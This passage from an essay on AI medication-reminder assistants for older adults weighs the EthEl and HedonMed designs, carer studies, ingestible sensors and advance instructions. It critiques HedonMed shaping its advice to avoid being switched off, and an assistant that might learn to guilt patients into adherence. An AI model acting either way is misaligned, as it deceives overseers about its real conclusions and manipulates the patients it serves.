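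The result depends heavily on what the GP enters. Missing one blood pressure tablet usually does little harm, so the GP could reasonably enter "no harm". The advantage on harm would then stay at 0, and the advantage on benefit could never exceed 2, which is below the threshold. If the program treated each morning's dose separately, Mrs Alder could refuse the tablet every day for a month and nobody would be told.

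### What the rule misses

None of EthEl's five inputs covers harm from taking the medicine. Mrs Alder's near fall is the most important fact about her refusal, but EthEl would treat that refusal exactly like one made because the tablet tastes bitter. When the email finally went out, it would report only that she was missing a useful drug, and the GP might reply by urging her to take it.

The rule also treats notifying as a way of challenging the patient, so notifying loses points for autonomy. But on Thursday Mrs Alder might want the GP to know straight away. Reporting her refusal to him supports her decision if the report explains that she feels dizzy, but puts pressure on her if it describes her as difficult. A better program would ask why she was refusing and whether she wanted help to contact someone, then send her reason in her own words.

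The later rule also fails to account for doubtful capacity. On Friday she is feverish and confused, but the drug, the delay and the possible harm are the same as on Thursday, so the rule gives the same result. Under the earlier scheme, a doctor could record the difference by giving +2 for accepting a fully autonomous refusal and +1 for accepting a doubtful one. The later scale for autonomy stops at +1, so it can't make that distinction.

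The wording in Scientific American, which assumes a competent adult patient, also omits the condition about autonomy. Under that version, the robot should challenge a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely damage the patient's welfare. The robot would therefore challenge the religious patient about his antibiotic, contrary to the ethicists' answer. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, by contrast, describes EthEl as a system that never overrides a fully autonomous decision. If philosophers and the system's own designers can describe the rule so differently, a family buying a similar device would have little chance of knowing which version it contained.

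An imagined day in an assisted living home shows how the later design might behave. The robot reminds a resident to take a medicine that will make him more comfortable. He is busy talking and says he will take it later, and the robot accepts that. It reminds him again at the point when, according to a doctor, he will soon be in a lot of pain. He ignores it, so the robot explains why it can't accept another delay and then tells a nurse. Explaining before reporting is considerate, and designers should copy it. But the robot never finds out whether he has his own reason for waiting.

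A more basic objection is about whose ethics the machine should follow. *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot* points out that neither philosophers nor the public agree on moral principles. Anderson and Anderson reply that people can agree about particular cases without agreeing on a theory, and that machines should probably not act where ethicists disagree. This is a good reply, but it limits EthEl more than it may seem to. Ethicists might agree that a robot should fetch help for someone in severe pain, but they are less likely to agree on how often it should remind a competent woman who has already said no.

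### A machine that counts only welfare

*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* proposes that future machines should go further than EthEl and aim at welfare alone. Its hypothetical system, HedonMed, would look for any action with good enough consequences for everyone affected. It would count a patient's control over her own life as an important part of her happiness, but on rare occasions it would override even a fully autonomous refusal for the sake of welfare.

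HedonMed is attractive because it would consider Mrs Alder's dizziness, her stroke risk and her dislike of interference together. It would have no reason to urge her to take a tablet that was making her worse. When it lacked time or information, it would fall back on ordinary moral rules. According to the paper, the technology for the full calculation doesn't exist. A household assistant will also rarely know enough about Mrs Alder to attempt it.

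The main difficulty with HedonMed would remain even if it had perfect information, because it counts everyone's happiness equally. A son's worry is therefore a reason to make his mother take her tablet. If he worried enough, the machine could pressure her to take it to spare his feelings, and nothing in the theory gives her the final say over her own body.

The paper suggests that HedonMed should withhold any decision so shocking that people would switch it off, which would keep it acceptable to doctors. But if it chose its advice partly to avoid being switched off, Mrs Alder's GP would have less reason to trust its recommendations, because he couldn't tell whether they were its real conclusions or only what it predicted he would tolerate.

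### Reminding, persuading, nagging, locking and reporting

People often use "support" for all of these, though they affect Mrs Alder quite differently.

| Action | Example | When it helps | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminding | "Your morning tablets are due" | She may have forgotten | She has already refused |
| Persuading | Telling her that the GP could try another drug | It gives her a true and relevant fact | It uses guilt, fear or a false voice |
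| Nagging | Repeating the prompt every few minutes | Seldom, except when she wants it | She gives in to stop the noise |
| Locking | Keeping back a second sleeping pill | She agreed to a limit that protects her | The machine withholds one medicine until she takes another |
| Reporting | Telling the GP about the dizziness | She wants help, or has agreed to the message | A relative learns more than she chose to share |

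Slides posted online by Internet2 (2017), an American research network, show how the designers of EthEl scored some of these actions for a care robot. For respecting autonomy, a reminder scored 0, a warning −1 and notifying someone −2. The order seems right, but giving every reminder the same score ignores the effect of repetition. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* describes a hypothetical machine that reminds a patient every five minutes for two hours before it considers notifying anyone. Most people would find those 24 reminders harder to bear than one phone call from a nurse.

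Once Mrs Alder has answered "no, it makes me dizzy", another reminder can work only by wearing her down. After a refusal, an assistant should therefore do something other than repeat the reminder. It could ask for the person's reason, offer one relevant fact if it has one, and then not raise the matter again until something changes, such as the next dose falling due or the GP replying.

Persuasion is acceptable when it would still work if the older person knew exactly what the assistant was doing. "The GP can try a lower dose" passes that test. "Your son will be so disappointed" may be true, but it appeals to her guilt and gives her no information about the tablet. An assistant that talks to her every day could learn which remarks get her to take her tablets, so a designer who rewarded it only for adherence might unintentionally train it to use guilt.

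A locked dispenser can't force anyone to swallow a tablet, but it can be used to pressure them by withholding another medicine. If it held back an older woman's sleeping pill until she took her blood pressure tablet, that would be a threat, however politely the screen worded it. No household assistant should have a setting that allows this.

### What older adults and carers want

Singh and Martin-Hammond ran separate workshops over four months in 2024 for three older adults receiving care and six family carers (*Exploring Expectations, Ethical Dimensions, and Values for Voice-Enabled AI Assistants*). Both groups imagined future voice assistants and then criticised their own ideas.

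Carers and older adults differed most clearly on persuasion. Carers said they had difficulty convincing older people to accept help, medicines or medical devices, and made this one of their top priorities for an assistant. The older adults, who did not share this priority, mainly wanted quick access to information and help connecting with other people. The difficulties they described included losing independence and control.

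The carers generally agreed that imitating someone's voice could help in particular situations, such as reading to a person who couldn't sleep. One carer imagined the actor Harrison Ford telling an older person that it was fine to wear adult diapers. Another, who was also an older adult, doubted that anyone needed this, since "a diaper is a diaper". In the other group, one participant was scared by machines that pretend to be human. An imitated voice might therefore comfort the person who sets it up more than the person who hears it.

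Four of the six carers also counted as older adults, so the disagreement may depend more on whether someone gives or receives care than on their age. The study had nine participants, all of whom used voice assistants or were interested in them, so it can show that the disagreement exists but not how common it is.

Both groups also worried about how an assistant would handle health data and wanted to understand how the assistant worked. Carers suggested that it should respond only to authorised people. That would keep a visitor from hearing Mrs Alder's medicines list, but it leaves open whether she or her son decides who is authorised.

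*Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) reviews studies in which many older adults preferred assistants that waited for a request. Some liked prompts such as exercise reminders, but insisted on being able to turn them off. They also wanted to oversee what the assistant shared with health professionals. One participant wanted it to tell others "I'm a happy person", which suggests that people care about how a report portrays them as well as whether it is accurate. For Mrs Alder, "felt dizzy and wants advice" is a fairer report of the same morning than "refused medication", which makes her sound stubborn.

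People can want control over their medicines and still want help from others. In interviews by Mahmood and colleagues, residents of assisted living were concerned that nursing staff brought their medicines at inconsistent times. They depended on other people and wanted those people to be reliable. A related idea from feminist philosophy, which An describes, is that a person can exercise autonomy by asking someone else to carry out her decision. If Mrs Alder asks her son to keep the dispenser key because she is afraid of taking a second sleeping pill, the lock is partly her own choice. It wouldn't be if he took the key without asking, although the dispenser would work the same way.

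Mahmood and colleagues also brought three reminder designs to their workshops. In one, the assistant proposed times based on the doctor's instructions and let the user correct them. In another, it first asked about the user's whole routine, and in the third it asked only what it needed to know for her medicines. All three designs let her influence when she took a tablet, but they didn't cover what should happen if she decided not to take it, which is where she and her family are most likely to disagree.

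Surveys could help fill this gap. Robohub's *Survey* (2016) asked the public about a case much like Mrs Alder's. Annie, an older woman living at home, refuses her medicine, and respondents choose which responses they would allow from a robot, depending on the health consequences. The researchers argued that patients, families and carers should help set the rules, and that wide disagreement would mean each user had to adjust the robot. The page presents the questions without results. Even a clear majority wouldn't settle what Annie's robot should do, because the respondents wouldn't have to live with the robot.

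### Who should hear about a refusal

LaRubbio, Grba and Freed (2025), in *Navigating Privacy and Trust*, describe a study by Chang and colleagues that asked older adults whom an assistant should work for. Participants looked at storyboards in which the assistant shared information within a care network. They wanted it to preserve the older person's control for as long as possible and to share more if her health declined.

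This is a sensible principle, but "declined" needs a definition. A son may think his mother has declined when she first misses a tablet, while she may not think so until she can't find her way home. They should agree in advance on which events count as decline and choose ones that people can check, such as two missed anticoagulant doses in a week or a stay in hospital. She would find it much harder to challenge a private score that the assistant calculates from her speech.

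The son also has a fair claim to information about his mother. If she falls, he may have to leave work, go with her to the emergency department and arrange more care. Keeping him ignorant of a real danger could also make him insist on more supervision later. But his interest is mostly in her safety, and he can get a lot of reassurance without seeing a record of every tablet. If he instead received a daily message that the dispenser was working and nothing needed his help, he would learn less about his mother and perhaps worry less.

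Pharmacists and GPs are in a different position because they can change the treatment. On Thursday the GP needs to know about the dizziness, but her son does not need to know unless she wants him to. Sending the same reports to both of them would be simpler to program, but she would have to give up her privacy to get medical help.

Privacy also affects what people reveal. According to LaRubbio and colleagues, older adults thought AI assistants could be useful for discussing subjects they might not raise with doctors or relatives, including sex, drug use, isolation and dementia. Mrs Alder might tell an assistant that she is refusing her tablets because they affect her sex life. If it told her son, she would probably never give it an honest reason again.

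Confidentiality should still have an exception for emergencies. If a user says she has taken a week's worth of her anticoagulant at once, the assistant should call for help and tell her that it is doing so. People accept a similar limit on confidentiality from doctors. The exception should cover only immediate danger, because almost any missed medicine could harm someone eventually.

### A tablet that reports when someone swallows it

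An assistant usually has to infer that someone has taken a tablet. Abilify MyCite, a tablet of the antipsychotic aripiprazole with a sensor inside, comes closer to detecting it. Stomach fluid activates the sensor, which signals a patch on the patient's skin. The patch sends the time to a phone app, and the patient can let doctors and chosen relatives see the record online. The FDA approved the tablet in 2017 for adults with schizophrenia and for some uses in bipolar disorder and depression.

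The sensor is better evidence of swallowing than a video, but a missing signal could mean that the patient skipped the tablet or that the patch came loose. The FDA warned that detection could be delayed or fail and that people should not rely on the system in real time or in an emergency. When it approved the tablet, it also noted that nobody had shown that the system improved adherence.

Aripiprazole, like other antipsychotics, also carries a warning about an increased risk of death in older patients with dementia-related psychosis, and it isn't approved for treating them. A perfect adherence record for such a patient could therefore mean that she was taking every dose of a drug that endangered her.

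Consent to the tablet has two parts, agreeing to take aripiprazole and agreeing to let other people know about each dose. A patient should be able to have the ordinary tablet without the sensor. If a doctor offered only the monitored version, or a relative made it a condition of her staying at home, her signature would be very weak evidence of what she wanted. This is a greater concern because aripiprazole is used to treat schizophrenia, and some people with schizophrenia already fear that others are watching them.

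Patients could use the app to block someone's access. This protects them in principle, but the person who is blocked may draw conclusions from it. If Mrs Alder used a similar system and her son's screen went blank, he would probably assume that she had stopped taking her tablets. He might then phone, turn up or threaten to arrange a care home. She would therefore feel unable to withdraw his access, even though she was legally free to. One remedy is for access to expire every month unless she renews it, so that a blank screen is ordinary and could have several innocent explanations.

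Blocking access doesn't erase what people have already seen or copied, and people other than relatives might want the record. An insurer could offer a discount to people who share it, which would in effect charge everyone else for privacy. A court could ask for it when deciding whether a patient had followed an order for treatment, and a care agency could use it to argue that a fall was the patient's fault. A company's buyer can also acquire the data. Proteus Digital Health, which developed the sensor, filed for bankruptcy in 2020, and the drug's maker, Otsuka, bought its assets. A consent form should therefore specify who may receive the data, for what purpose, and what happens to the data if the company closes.

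Like the dispenser's log, a sensor in Mrs Alder's blood pressure tablet couldn't have shown why she refused it.

### Instructions made in advance

*Machine Ethics in Care* discusses the idea of designing a care robot as a "moral avatar" that acts on its user's own values. This would avoid having to find one set of ethics for everybody. For Mrs Alder, it could begin with written instructions that she gives while her memory loss is mild:

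- If I refuse a tablet, ask me why once, and don't ask again until the next dose.
- Tell my pharmacist about any refused anticoagulant the same day.
- Tell my son if I refuse it two days running, and tell me that you have done so.
- Never give me a false name for a medicine, even if that would calm me.

Such instructions are most useful for choices on which reasonable people differ, such as how much her son should hear. If she later loses the capacity to decide, her carers can also follow them instead of guessing what she would want. She should discuss them with her pharmacist, who may know that two days is too long to wait with her drug.

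Advance instructions have limited legal force, and refusals carry more weight than requests. Under the Mental Capacity Act in England and Wales, an adult with capacity can make an advance decision refusing a specified treatment in case she later loses capacity. Doctors must follow the decision if it is valid and applies to the situation. A decision to refuse life-sustaining treatment must be in writing, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if her life is at risk. She can't use an advance decision to demand a treatment. An instruction to keep offering her the blood pressure tablet would be evidence of her wishes when others decided what was in her best interests, but it wouldn't bind them.

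She also cannot use an advance instruction to overrule her own later refusal while she still has capacity. Suppose she writes in January, "Make me take my tablets, whatever I say", but on Thursday she understands the choice and refuses. The assistant may remind her of what she wrote, which she might find useful, but her refusal stands. She may have changed her mind, and the near fall gave her a good reason to.

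That near fall also makes her instruction harder to interpret. In January she was probably imagining mornings when she felt lazy or forgetful, rather than a tablet that made her fall. The law provides for this problem in advance refusals, which don't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that unanticipated circumstances have arisen that would have affected the person's decision. A language model could process the wording of her instruction correctly and still misinterpret its purpose. If she writes down her reasons as well as her instructions, a person can more easily judge whether those reasons still hold.

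The hardest case is when dementia changes what she cares about. Suppose she valued a long life above everything when she wrote the instructions, but five years later she is content, remembers none of this and cries whenever someone offers her a tablet. One view is that her earlier values should govern, because they express the character of her whole life and she formed them when she could still reflect. The opposing view is that carers should respond to the woman as she is now, and that her distress matters whatever she once preferred. For treatment she requested, English law requires those deciding for her to consider both her past and her present wishes. An assistant shouldn't settle the conflict by carrying out whichever instruction it has on file.

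An older adult's capacity to make decisions can fluctuate, so someone should assess it before any instructions for times when the person can't decide take effect. Those instructions should lapse when the person regains capacity.

Finally, instructions to the assistant can go out of date, just as medicines lists do. If a GP pauses a patient's blood pressure tablet, any earlier instruction to remind her about it should stop at the same time. Each instruction should name the drug, the date and the person who entered it. The person's name matters because a son setting up the dispenser may fill in his mother's wishes himself, and the assistant would then present them to her as her own.
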